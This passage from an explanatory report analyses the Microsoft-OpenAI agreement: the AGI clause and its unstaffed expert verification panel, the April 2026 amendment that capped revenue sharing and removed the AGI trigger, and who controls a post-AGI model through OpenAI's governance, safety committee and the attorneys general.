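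The classification also depended on OpenAI's intentions, which could change. If OpenAI had decided in 2029 to sell its internal model, Microsoft could have claimed it from then on as a released model. The classification would have been harder if OpenAI had tested a model internally for a year while saying it might release it. Microsoft would have argued that the model was never "intended for internal deployment or research only", and OpenAI would have argued that it had not yet decided.

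Keeping the model internal would have been expensive for OpenAI because it needed revenue to pay for its computing. It would have made sense mainly if the model was worth more for doing research than as a product, for example because it could greatly speed up the development of its successor. A model that capable would also be among the most likely to meet the contract's definition of AGI. The October agreement therefore protected Microsoft well against losing the AI products OpenAI sold, but much less against OpenAI keeping its most powerful system for itself.

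## The expert panel that was to verify AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025 that "an independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's exclusive rights, its revenue share and its access to OpenAI's research all depended on this panel, which the companies described in a single sentence. The panel could not start the process, and nothing in the announcement suggests that Microsoft could either.

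Press coverage often implied that the panel itself would declare AGI. Edwards described the process correctly, but the article's headline was that an expert panel "will determine AGI arrival". TechRadar was more accurate when it wrote that outside experts would have to "sign off" on OpenAI's claim.

The difference would have mattered if OpenAI had reached AGI without declaring it. Suppose that in 2027 it had a system that most experts thought met the contract's definition. A panel with the power to declare AGI could have examined the system and ended Microsoft's exclusivity. Under the announced terms, nothing would have happened until OpenAI declared AGI.

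### What the companies kept private

Microsoft and OpenAI did not disclose who would serve on the panel or who would choose them, as Edwards noted on the day of the announcement. A week later, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* noted that the panel's criteria were missing too. The companies also did not explain how certain the experts had to be, whether they could test unreleased models, how long they had to decide, or whether either company could appeal. Nor did they specify who would make the declaration for OpenAI. Under the original clause, the nonprofit's board was to make it, but by October 2025 OpenAI also had a new for-profit corporation with its own directors.

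The investor Brad Gerstner interviewed Altman and Nadella two days after the announcement in an episode of his podcast BG2, *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella*. His understanding was that the companies would "select a jury", which would have to make a "relatively quick decision". Neither guest corrected him, and both called the process a good one.

Altman and Nadella's silence is weak evidence that Gerstner was right. Altman corrected Gerstner on another point, the date when Azure's exclusivity would end. But Nadella didn't correct him when he said the revenue share would run until 2032, although Nadella had told investors the day before that it would end by 2030.

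On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the new deals did not change the terms they had announced in October. They added that the contract's definition of AGI and "the process for determining if it has been achieved" remained the same. The panel was therefore still part of the contract, though it may not have had any members.

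Two months later, the companies amended the agreement and ended the panel's known role. As of early December 2026, neither had publicly named a member or said that the panel was ever formed. They may never have needed to choose anyone, because a contract can leave appointments until the panel is needed, and OpenAI is not known to have declared that it had achieved AGI.

### Expert determination and arbitration

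Companies often agree in advance to let an outside specialist settle a narrow technical question. If the buyer and seller of a business disagree about the value of its unsold goods, for example, their contract may let an independent accountant decide. Lawyers call this expert determination. The expert can usually investigate without a hearing and rely on professional knowledge as well as what the two sides submit.

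An arbitrator is more like a private judge who hears evidence and argument from both sides, interprets the contract and can order one side to pay the other. US courts enforce arbitrators' decisions with few exceptions, such as fraud or evident bias. An expert's finding is usually binding only because the parties agreed to accept it, so if one party ignores it, the other may have to sue for breach of contract.

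The announced process sounds more like expert determination than arbitration, because a panel of experts would have answered one question. But the companies used neither term, and arbitrators can be experts too.

The distinction could have decided who interpreted the definition of AGI. Suppose OpenAI had declared AGI and Microsoft had objected that "economically valuable work" includes nursing and bricklaying. Experts could judge whether a system can do a nurse's job, but what the phrase means in a contract is a legal question, which an arbitrator could normally answer. If the panel's role was only to determine facts, Microsoft could have asked a court to interpret the phrase before the experts tested anything.

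Delaware's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Chicago Bridge & Iron v. Westinghouse* (2017). Westinghouse had bought a nuclear construction business and then claimed more than $2 billion from the seller through a price adjustment. The contract sent disputes about the adjustment to an independent auditor, who would act as an expert and not as an arbitrator. Westinghouse wanted the auditor to consider whether the seller's past accounts had followed accounting rules. The court did not allow this because it read the contract as giving the auditor a much narrower job.

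### What would have made the panel independent

We can say little about how independent the panel would have been without knowing how the companies would have chosen its members. In many commercial disputes, each side picks one member and those two pick a third, who often has the deciding vote. If Microsoft and OpenAI had to agree on every member instead, Microsoft could have stalled by rejecting names. Contracts usually prevent this by letting an outside body appoint members if the parties can't agree.

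It would also have been better to appoint the members before OpenAI had a system it could declare to be AGI. Many AI researchers have published their views on how close AGI is, so after a declaration, each company could have looked for candidates whose views supported its position.

Conflicts of interest would have been hard to avoid. Many of the people best able to judge an advanced model have worked for, own shares in or receive research money from an AI company. A panellist with OpenAI shares would have gained from ending the revenue share, and one employed by Amazon would have gained from ending Azure's exclusivity. Excluding everyone with such ties would have left few people who knew the newest systems well. Labour economists would have been useful members because the definition is about paid work and few labour economists depend on AI companies for income.

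Even an unbiased panel would have needed good access to the model, which OpenAI controlled. If OpenAI had chosen the tests, the experts could have done little more than check that it reported the results honestly. To judge whether a system was "highly autonomous", they would have needed to give it whole jobs of their own choosing and watch it work for weeks without help from OpenAI's staff.

The voting rule could have mattered as much as the choice of members. If each of three experts independently had a 60 percent chance of finding that a borderline system was AGI, the panel would have had about a 65 percent chance of verifying it by majority vote, but only a 22 percent chance if the decision had to be unanimous.

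A slow panel would have favoured Microsoft, because OpenAI had to keep paying the revenue share until the panel verified AGI. On BG2, Gerstner gave OpenAI's reported revenue for 2025 as $13 billion. A 20 percent share of that is roughly $220 million a month, so six months of testing would have cost OpenAI about $1.3 billion, even if the panel had eventually agreed with it. GeekWire's higher figure, more than $20 billion, was the annual rate that sales had reached by the end of 2025.

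### Reasons to declare AGI and reasons to wait

*OpenAI has an AGI problem* argued that Microsoft had an obvious incentive to "add friction" to OpenAI's process for announcing AGI, and the expert panel did add friction. The Verge reported in late 2024 that OpenAI intended to combine its large language models and declare the result AGI, but it did not name its source, so the report is weak evidence of a real plan. If OpenAI had tried this under the October 2025 terms, it would have had to persuade outsiders that the combined system was more than existing models under a new name.

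OpenAI still had a lot to gain from verification. It would have saved about $2.6 billion a year at 2025 revenue, become free to offer its models through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and stopped sharing new research methods with Microsoft. Microsoft would have lost roughly what OpenAI gained, but it would have recovered some of the money through its 27 percent stake in OpenAI. If OpenAI's value had risen by the amount it saved, Microsoft's net loss from the revenue share would have been about $1.9 billion a year instead of $2.6 billion.

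Amazon reportedly attached an AGI condition to its investment in OpenAI. If Amazon would have accepted the panel's verdict, that condition may have given OpenAI another reason to declare AGI.

The risk of rejection gave OpenAI a reason to delay declaring AGI. Suppose that, with rising sales, verification would have saved OpenAI $12 billion over three years, but the panel had only a 20 percent chance of agreeing. The expected saving would have been $2.4 billion. With an 80 percent chance of rejection, waiting would have been the better choice if a rejection cost OpenAI and its shareholders more than $3 billion. That was less than half a percent of OpenAI's early 2026 valuation. Microsoft could also have cited the panel's reasons against OpenAI's next attempt.

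Declaring AGI would have drawn attention to a system that OpenAI might have preferred to keep secret. The expert panel would have had to examine it, and governments would probably have wanted to as well. The declaration would also have freed Microsoft from the compute thresholds.

OpenAI also needed a good relationship with Microsoft. Altman told Gerstner that if OpenAI had superintelligence tomorrow, it would still want Microsoft's help getting the product to people. He was appearing with Nadella and had every reason to be polite, but the remark also fairly described OpenAI's position, since the company had just committed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft.

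No published term required OpenAI to make a declaration when it believed it had reached AGI. Microsoft would have had little reason to object to a delay, since it would have kept its exclusive rights and revenue share in the meantime. Those most likely to lose from a delay were governments, workers and others outside the contract who would have wanted to know that such a system existed.

### What Altman and Nadella said about declaring AGI

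Both chief executives dismissed the term AGI while their contract depended on it. Altman said in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder. That March, OpenAI had written that it now saw the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". This is a sensible view of gradual progress, but it is hard to reconcile with a contract in which rights worth billions of dollars end at a single point.

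Nadella, who had made his "benchmark hacking" remark in February 2025, discussed AGI again in an interview on the day the companies announced the panel. TBPN Digest's summary, *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025), reports that he and Altman agreed the term had become "nonsensical" because people had redefined it so often. Nadella preferred to ask whether AI was reliable in a particular field. In programming, his test was whether people could trust an agent's work as much as they trust a compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions.

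OpenAI's leaders were also setting goals that did not depend on the contract's definition. Altman and Pachocki, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, said they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They would "define what that means" rather than try to "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI". To meet the contract's definition, OpenAI would have had to show that such a system could do many other jobs too, because research is a small part of the world's paid work.

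In a late 2025 podcast, Altman said that OpenAI had built AGI. He proposed that everyone agree it "kinda went whooshing by" and move on to defining superintelligence, Windows Central reported. He also said of AGI that "we never defined that", although OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had contained a definition since 2019.

Altman wavered again in a profile that Forbes published in early 2026. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Expects to Get What He Wants* quotes him telling the magazine, "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it." He later said he meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". Nadella told Forbes he did not think AI was "anywhere close" to AGI and added, "It's not about Sam or me declaring it."

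Nadella was right that neither he nor Altman could settle the question alone. But under the contract, the panel could act only after OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI, and as chief executive Altman would surely have had a large say in that declaration. His retraction suggests he knew the difference between talking loosely about AGI and making a claim with legal consequences. If he had believed OpenAI met the contract's definition, he could have pressed for a formal declaration, but there is no public sign that he did.

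### Whether the panel made the decision more trustworthy

The case for the panel is that OpenAI stood to gain billions of dollars from a finding of AGI, so people had reason to distrust its judgement. Experts with no stake in the result would be more honest about whether a system met the definition, and their agreement would make a declaration more believable.

However, independent experts would still have had to apply a vague definition. In the earlier example of the imaginary town, the same system passed or failed depending on how the work was counted, and honest experts could disagree about which method to use. The result might then have depended on who was on the panel, which an independent panel is supposed to prevent.

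The panel could have applied a vague standard in clear cases, as juries do when they decide whether a driver took "reasonable care". That standard works well enough because most cases are not close. The panel could similarly have rejected a chatbot that passed exams but could not hold down a job. But OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI as soon as it had a plausible argument, so the panel's first case might well have been a close one. The panel would also have had no earlier decisions to guide it, whereas courts have centuries of them.

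Nadella told investors on Microsoft's October 2025 earnings call that the new agreement "creates more certainty" about the company's IP rights, even regarding the definition of AGI. Much of that certainty came from the right to use OpenAI's models after AGI. A vague definition was less of a risk because Microsoft would now lose less from a wrong decision about whether AGI had been reached.

The Decoder objected that the process had no public standards, independent oversight or transparency, and that the companies with the most at stake were "making the call". That last claim goes too far if the panel was independent. But its members would have had no evident duty to the public, and the companies did not promise to publish the reasons for a decision. Under the original clause, the decision belonged to the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, who at least had a legal duty to its charitable mission.

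Governments and investors would have treated the panel's finding as news about the state of AI, and they would have needed to see the evidence to know how seriously to take it. One argument against this need for public evidence is that the panel had a private job, settling which rights one company held against another, and that it had no more reason to report to the public than an accountant who values a warehouse. That argument would be convincing if a verified AGI mattered only to Microsoft and OpenAI.

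The companies could also change the contract before the panel ruled. On BG2, Altman answered a question about calling in the "jury" by saying that the companies would "continue to be good partners to each other and figure out what makes sense". The companies renegotiated the contract within six months.

A panel can be useful in negotiations even if it never meets, because each company will compare any new offer with the ruling it expects. If OpenAI had been confident of winning verification in 2027, for example, it could have demanded a lot in return for giving up the AGI condition in 2026. But this bargaining would have benefited only the two companies. People who had hoped that independent experts would one day examine OpenAI's most capable system were not parties to the contract and could not stop the companies from dropping the panel.

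## The removal of the clause in April 2026

On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an amended agreement. None of the terms they described depends on AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products on any company's cloud. Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap.

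Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) published the same short statement but not the contract. The table compares that statement with the October 2025 terms.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including post-AGI models | Through 2032; post-AGI models not mentioned |
| Exclusive IP rights | Until AGI or through 2030 | None |
| Where OpenAI can sell | API on Azure only, with few exceptions; other products on any cloud | Everything on any cloud, but first on Azure |
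| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030; no known cap | Through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a cap, whatever the technical progress |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of its sales of OpenAI's models | None |
| Research IP, including internal-only models | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030 | Not mentioned |
| Compute thresholds | Until OpenAI declared AGI | Not mentioned |
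| Safety guardrails on post-AGI models | Required | Not mentioned |
| Expert panel | Verifies a declaration of AGI | Not mentioned |

Microsoft kept one advantage over other cloud companies. OpenAI must launch its products on Azure first, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support" what a product needs. Suppose OpenAI builds a service that needs a feature Azure lacks, and Microsoft promises to add it within a year. Read literally, the exception would not apply, because Microsoft has chosen to support the feature, so OpenAI would have to wait. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, paraphrases the condition as Microsoft being "unable or unwilling". Under that wording, OpenAI could launch elsewhere at once. The companies did not specify how long Azure's head start lasts.

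The end of Microsoft's payments to OpenAI gives the two companies a new reason to compete for customers. According to The Information's reporting, which The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* summarizes, Microsoft had been giving OpenAI 20 percent of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models through Azure. If a bank bought $10 million of access through Azure, OpenAI received $2 million. OpenAI now receives nothing from such a sale, unless the contract includes an undisclosed payment, so it would rather sell to the bank directly or through Amazon.

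Muppidi and Holmes report in *Microsoft Has Generated More Than $30 Billion in Revenue From OpenAI's Technology* that businesses bought more access to OpenAI's models directly from OpenAI than from Microsoft, even during the three years when Microsoft was the only cloud provider selling them.

### Why the wording seems to end the clause

Neither company appears to have said outright that the AGI clause is gone. The closest they came was saying that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". AGI was the only technical progress known to affect those payments under the October agreement, so the phrase would have little purpose if a verified declaration of AGI could still stop them. Foley, The Decoder and Willison all concluded from the announcement that the clause was gone.

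The phrase applies only to the revenue share, but few other terms remain that AGI could end. Microsoft no longer has exclusive rights, and the October terms already included post-AGI models in its licence to models and products.

The Decoder went further and reported as new a protection that Microsoft had won six months earlier: the licence lasts through 2032 "regardless of how far the technology advances". In April the companies wrote only that Microsoft "will continue to have" the licence. That wording suggests that the licence still covers post-AGI models, but the companies no longer mentioned them explicitly.

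### What the companies left out

An amendment normally changes only the terms it names. Only a summary of this amendment is public, so terms missing from the summary may still be in force, or the companies may have removed them without announcing it.

If OpenAI declared AGI in 2028, the effect on Microsoft's research rights would depend on what the companies agreed in April. If the October terms on research IP survived, the expert panel would still have to decide whether to verify the declaration, and verification would end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential methods and internal models about two years early. If the companies removed the AGI condition from those rights, the panel would have nothing to decide. Microsoft may also have given up its research rights in April, since the companies mentioned only a licence for "models and products".

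The companies said they wanted to simplify the partnership, which is a modest reason to think they dropped the panel. Keeping one for a single set of rights that expires after 2030 would be a lot of trouble. But this is a guess about what the companies would find convenient, and the usual rule about amendments is a reason to think the panel remains.

Microsoft's later disclosures do not settle the question. Microsoft wrote in its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for the year to June, that it had extended the partnership in October 2025 and April 2026 and that it holds rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, "including models and infrastructure, for integration into our products". That description does not mention research methods, but it is a one-sentence summary for investors, not a full list of rights. Neither this passage nor the note about OpenAI in Microsoft's accounts mentions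 AGI, the panel or the cap.

Two days after the amendment, Microsoft told investors on an earnings call that it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to lower its costs, and gave examples from Copilot. Microsoft could do this kind of work with its licence to the models alone, so the remark does not show whether it still has access to OpenAI's research.

OpenAI's confidential filing for a share listing may eventually provide a better answer. OpenAI announced the filing on 8 June 2026 but had not decided on timing and said "it may be a while" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). No public version is known as of early December 2026. US rules require a company to publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, but it can still black out some terms of the attached contracts.

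Neither company is known to have announced another amendment between April and early December 2026, although some reports from July give the impression that there was one. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, wrote on 28 July that the companies had "revised their partnership again", but the change Malik described, Microsoft losing its exclusive access, dates from April. Microsoft's annual report, which appeared at about the same time as Malik's article, lists no extension after April.

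### The cap on OpenAI's payments

The companies did not disclose the revenue-sharing cap. The Information put it at $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement, but Reuters could not immediately verify the figure (*OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at US$38 billion*). At the reported rate of 20 percent, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion in sales.

*An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), a report for the financial research company PitchBook, uses OpenAI's own revenue projections to estimate that its payments could have reached $108 billion to $135 billion through 2030 without the cap. The $38 billion cap would therefore save OpenAI $70 billion to $97 billion. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives only the higher figure. Both figures depend on OpenAI growing as fast as it projects. The cap would save it nothing if its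 total revenue by the end of 2030 were less than $190 billion.

Rolfes expects OpenAI to reach the cap around 2028, which looks early given the report's other figures. Rolfes gives a revenue target of about $30 billion for 2026 and a projection of about $62 billion for 2028. If 2027 revenue falls halfway between them, OpenAI's revenue would total $138 billion over the three years, and it would owe Microsoft about $28 billion. The companies have not disclosed whether payments from before the amendment count towards the cap, but including those for 2025 would add less than $3 billion, so OpenAI would still not reach the cap until 2029.

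Sources also disagree about when the payments would have ended under the October terms. Sacra's *OpenAI 20% Revenue Share to Microsoft* gives 2032, which would mean the amendment also saved OpenAI two years of payments. Nadella's statement to investors that the payments would end by 2030 is better evidence.

### What the cap does to Microsoft's incentives

Under the October terms, Microsoft received about 20 cents of every extra dollar that OpenAI earned. It still does, but only until the total reaches the cap. If OpenAI is certain to reach the cap before the end of 2030, the revenue share works like a fixed debt, because higher sales would bring Microsoft its money sooner without increasing the total.

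The cap on revenue-share payments gives Microsoft less reason to welcome OpenAI's sales on other clouds. For example, OpenAI might earn $10 million from a customer it reaches through Amazon. If the revenue share covers such sales, Microsoft gets $2 million if OpenAI has not yet reached the cap and nothing if it has. Once the cap is reached, Microsoft would benefit from the sale only as a shareholder, and it could earn more by persuading the customer to use Azure, even with a rival's model.

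The revenue share is a fairly small part of what Microsoft earns from OpenAI. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, or about $6 billion a quarter. Rolfes puts OpenAI's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 at $5.7 billion, so a 20 percent share would be about $1.1 billion. Most of Microsoft's other revenue from OpenAI was probably payment for computing.

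Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI has since grown, reaching $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That was about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue and more than it made from Xbox. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) calls the concentration of Microsoft's AI revenue in one customer an enormous risk.

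Microsoft's stake in OpenAI matters even more. By June 2026 it had fallen to about 25 percent, worth $213 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, which is more than five times the reported cap. A 10 percent rise in OpenAI's value would add about $21 billion to the stake on paper.

Microsoft therefore still has strong reasons to want OpenAI to succeed, but its interests as a supplier and as a shareholder can conflict. It earns more as a supplier when OpenAI spends heavily on Azure, while its stake in OpenAI is worth more if OpenAI keeps its costs down. The cap makes both interests more important relative to the revenue share.

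### Why the companies changed the agreement

In their statement, Microsoft and OpenAI cited the "rapid pace of innovation" and a wish for flexibility and certainty. These reasons are too general to explain why they renegotiated a contract only six months old.

OpenAI's deal with Amazon explains the timing better. In February 2026, Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, became the only outside cloud provider to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. OpenAI also planned to buy 2 gigawatts of computing capacity based on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip.

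The October agreement kept OpenAI's API on Azure but allowed other products on any cloud. A platform like Frontier was hard to classify, because customers use it to build their own agents on OpenAI's models. Microsoft could have argued that Frontier was effectively an API. Foley writes that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the deal but took no legal action.

The Information reported that OpenAI's plan to sell through AWS directly prompted the new talks. Microsoft worried that the plan would violate the Azure contract, and Altman and Nadella negotiated the changes themselves over several weeks. The Amazon deal is public, but the claim that it caused the amendment rests on The Information's reporting alone. The claim is convincing because the amendment settled the dispute by letting OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud.

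The companies most likely removed the AGI condition as part of an exchange. Microsoft gave up its exclusivity years early, and in return it got payments that a finding of AGI could not stop and no longer had to make payments of its own. Neither company has described the bargain this way, but the dispute does not explain the removal, since Microsoft could have let OpenAI sell through Amazon and kept the condition.

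OpenAI's preparations to list its shares may also have contributed. The Information reported that the cap could help OpenAI make a stronger long-term case to investors, and OpenAI filed its confidential paperwork for the listing six weeks after the amendment. Fortune (2026) reported that an OpenAI executive explained the listing to the Associated Press by saying public markets were much bigger than private ones. But neither company has publicly linked the listing to the amendment.

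The link is still plausible. Without the amendment, OpenAI would have had to tell investors that a fifth of its revenue would go to Microsoft through 2030, unless a panel with no publicly named members decided sooner that OpenAI had built AGI. A fixed end date and a maximum payment are much easier to include in a financial forecast. Amazon's investment may have added to the pressure, since part of the investment reportedly depended on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI.

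Analysts offered other explanations with less evidence. Wes Miller of the research firm Directions on Microsoft told Foley that the change should "help distract regulators" concerned about Microsoft locking in customers, though he did not claim that this was the companies' aim. His colleague David Berry thought Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI and pointed to Microsoft's work with Anthropic, a rival AI company. That fits Microsoft's growing choice of models, but its revenue from OpenAI has kept rising.

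### Who gained from removing the AGI trigger

OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments by having AGI verified, in exchange for the cap. This was a good trade unless OpenAI expected verification very soon. Suppose that OpenAI would have paid $120 billion through 2030 without a cap, and that the panel might have verified AGI at the end of 2027, after OpenAI had paid $15 billion. OpenAI would have expected to pay less under the old terms only if it saw at least a 78 percent chance of verification on that date.

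The trigger would have been worth more if OpenAI grew slowly. If OpenAI's uncapped payments would have totalled only $50 billion, a 34 percent chance of verification would have been enough to make the old terms cheaper. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how likely it thought verification was. But the contract's definition of AGI covered most of the economy's paid work, so even 34 percent by the end of 2027 would have been optimistic.

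An AGI finding can no longer stop the payments to Microsoft, but this protects at most $38 billion. Nadella had told investors in October 2025 that he did not expect AGI, as the contract defined it, anytime soon. If he was right, Microsoft gave up tens of billions of dollars for protection against something unlikely. It would recover part of this through its 25 percent stake in OpenAI, which would gain about $20 billion if OpenAI's value rose by the $82 billion that the cap would save in the first example.

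Taken alone, removing the AGI trigger therefore helped Microsoft, but the cap probably helped OpenAI more than the removal helped Microsoft, provided that OpenAI's sales grow roughly as it projects. OpenAI can also now license its technology to Microsoft's rivals and sell its API on their clouds. It would otherwise have had to wait until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030.

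## Who could run, share or withhold a post-AGI system

If OpenAI built an AGI now, its contract with Microsoft would only partly determine who controlled it. Control would also depend on OpenAI's own governance and on promises it made in October 2025 to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who agreed in return not to oppose its restructuring.

"Control" can mean at least five powers, and no single organization has all of them. The table shows who appears to hold each as of December 2026.

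| Power | Who holds it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to train or release a model | OpenAI Group's management and board | The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release |
| Holding and running the weights | OpenAI, and Microsoft for models that its licence covers | Microsoft's licence ends after 2032, and its right to internal models is uncertain |
| Licensing the technology to others | OpenAI Group | It cannot take back Microsoft's licence, and it needs the Foundation's approval to sell material assets |
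| Appointing OpenAI Group's directors | The Foundation's board | Shareholders can remove some directors but cannot choose any |
| Collecting the profits | Microsoft (about 25 percent), the Foundation (about 23 percent), and employees and other investors (the rest) | OpenAI also pays Microsoft a capped share of its revenue through 2030 |

Cloud companies such as Amazon may store the weights of models they run for OpenAI, but they cannot lawfully use those models for themselves without a licence.

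Governments hold none of the five powers directly, though they can restrict how OpenAI uses them. California's SB 53 lets the state penalize OpenAI for breaking its own published safety framework. The US government could also become a shareholder. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the government 5 percent of their equity, according to a September 2026 report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring.

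### What Microsoft's stake gives it

Microsoft reported that it owned about 25 percent of OpenAI in June 2026, on an as-converted basis. It accounts for the stake using the equity method, which companies generally use when they have significant influence over a business but do not control it. Microsoft does not mention any voting or approval rights in the notes on OpenAI in its accounts.

Microsoft cannot elect anyone to OpenAI Group's board, because only the Foundation appoints directors. But shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

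Microsoft could probably decide whether such a vote succeeded. The Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, or about 23 percent of OpenAI at its $852 billion valuation. If the Foundation opposed a removal, employees and other investors would have about 52 percent of the votes, well short of the two-thirds needed. With Microsoft, they would have 77 percent. This assumes that votes are proportional to ownership, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

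It is unclear whether Microsoft still has anything like its old right to approve Major Decisions, which had given it the power to block the restructuring. That right belonged to investors in OpenAI's limited liability company, which the recapitalization turned into OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft and OpenAI did not announce a replacement. Large investors in private companies often negotiate approval rights in unpublished agreements, so Microsoft may well have some.

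Delaware's default rules would give Microsoft much less power than the old veto did. A merger normally needs the board's approval and a majority of the voting shares, so a shareholder with 25 percent could not block one alone. Microsoft could sue the directors for failing to balance the interests they must consider, a right Delaware gives shareholders with at least 2 percent of a public benefit corporation.

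Microsoft's shares may also differ from other investors' shares. OpenAI writes that all its equity holders own "the same type of traditional stock", which rises in value with the company. But Microsoft writes in its annual report that its "liquidation rights and priorities differ from our underlying ownership interest". Liquidation rights determine who gets paid first, and how much, if a company closes or, often, if someone buys it. If a buyer paid $100 billion for OpenAI, Microsoft might receive more or less than $25 billion. These rights give Microsoft no say over what OpenAI does with a model.

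### How the Foundation chooses directors

The Foundation's power over the board comes from a special class of stock called Class N. A memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) sets out the rights this stock carries. As long as the Foundation holds it, the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, agree to a sale of material assets, or, with an exception for acquisitions, create new shares that vote on directors.

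Under these rules, the Foundation's directors, who have a legal duty to a charitable mission, choose the OpenAI Group directors who run the business. As of September 2026, every Foundation director except the computer scientist Zico Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. If OpenAI Group's directors approved a licence that was profitable but bad for the public, the Foundation could replace them, but most of the directors making that decision would be people who had approved the licence.

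The memorandum gave OpenAI a year from the recapitalization to have at least one more director serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026, with several weeks left, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not named one. The two directors OpenAI added in July joined both boards.

The Foundation also has a financial reason to want OpenAI to grow quickly. It holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias decisions about whether a model is safe to release. The concern is reasonable, but the Foundation's existing shares already create a similar bias because they also gain value when a product succeeds.

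The memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up its Class N stock. OpenAI's planned share listing might create pressure to do so, since new investors may want a say in choosing directors. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to an amendment that would end its sole right to appoint directors. The attorney general could use that time to go to court, but has no veto.

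### What the safety committee and the attorneys general can do

Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the committee's powers among Attorney General Kathy Jennings's conditions for not objecting to the restructuring. The committee can halt a model's release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

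Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize the campaign against the restructuring, called these two conditions "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

Under California's memorandum, OpenAI Group must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions relating to safety and security. OpenAI has not published this contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, and it has not explained what it counts as a safety and security issue. Releasing a model that could help people make weapons clearly qualifies, but releasing one that could put millions of people out of work may not.

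There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. But a delay harms OpenAI much less than cancelling a product would, so his testimony does not show what would happen if the committee wanted to stop a release permanently.

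The committee may also be too small for its job. It consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help it oversee OpenAI Group. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that OpenAI Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization".

The attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's promises, but they have no published right to approve a model, a licence or a declaration of AGI. Under Delaware law, Jennings represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". California's attorney general can meet OpenAI's senior leaders every quarter, hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review certain major changes, and take disputes to a court in San Francisco. Neither the memorandum nor Jennings's list of conditions mentions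 Microsoft.

### OpenAI sells a post-AGI model

Imagine that in 2028 OpenAI finishes a model that meets the contract's definition of AGI, and the safety committee allows its release.

Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft could have used the model through 2032 with safety guardrails. Until the expert panel verified AGI, OpenAI could have sold API access to most customers only through Azure and would have owed Microsoft a fifth of its revenue. After verification, OpenAI could have licensed the model to Amazon and kept everything it earned from new sales.

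Under the current terms, OpenAI could license the model to Amazon without declaring AGI. It could sell access on every cloud, although Azure would normally get the model first. OpenAI would still owe Microsoft a share of its revenue unless its payments had reached the cap.

Microsoft would also sell the model, in competition with OpenAI. If OpenAI refused to serve a foreign government because it did not trust that government with an AGI, Microsoft might still be willing to serve it. The companies have not said whether Microsoft has to follow OpenAI's rules about who can use a model. If it does not, OpenAI would decide when the AGI went on sale, but each company would decide for itself who could buy access from it.

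OpenAI might try to limit Microsoft's sales by invoking the safety guardrails the two companies agreed on in October 2025, if the amendment announced in April 2026 left them in place.

### OpenAI keeps the model for itself

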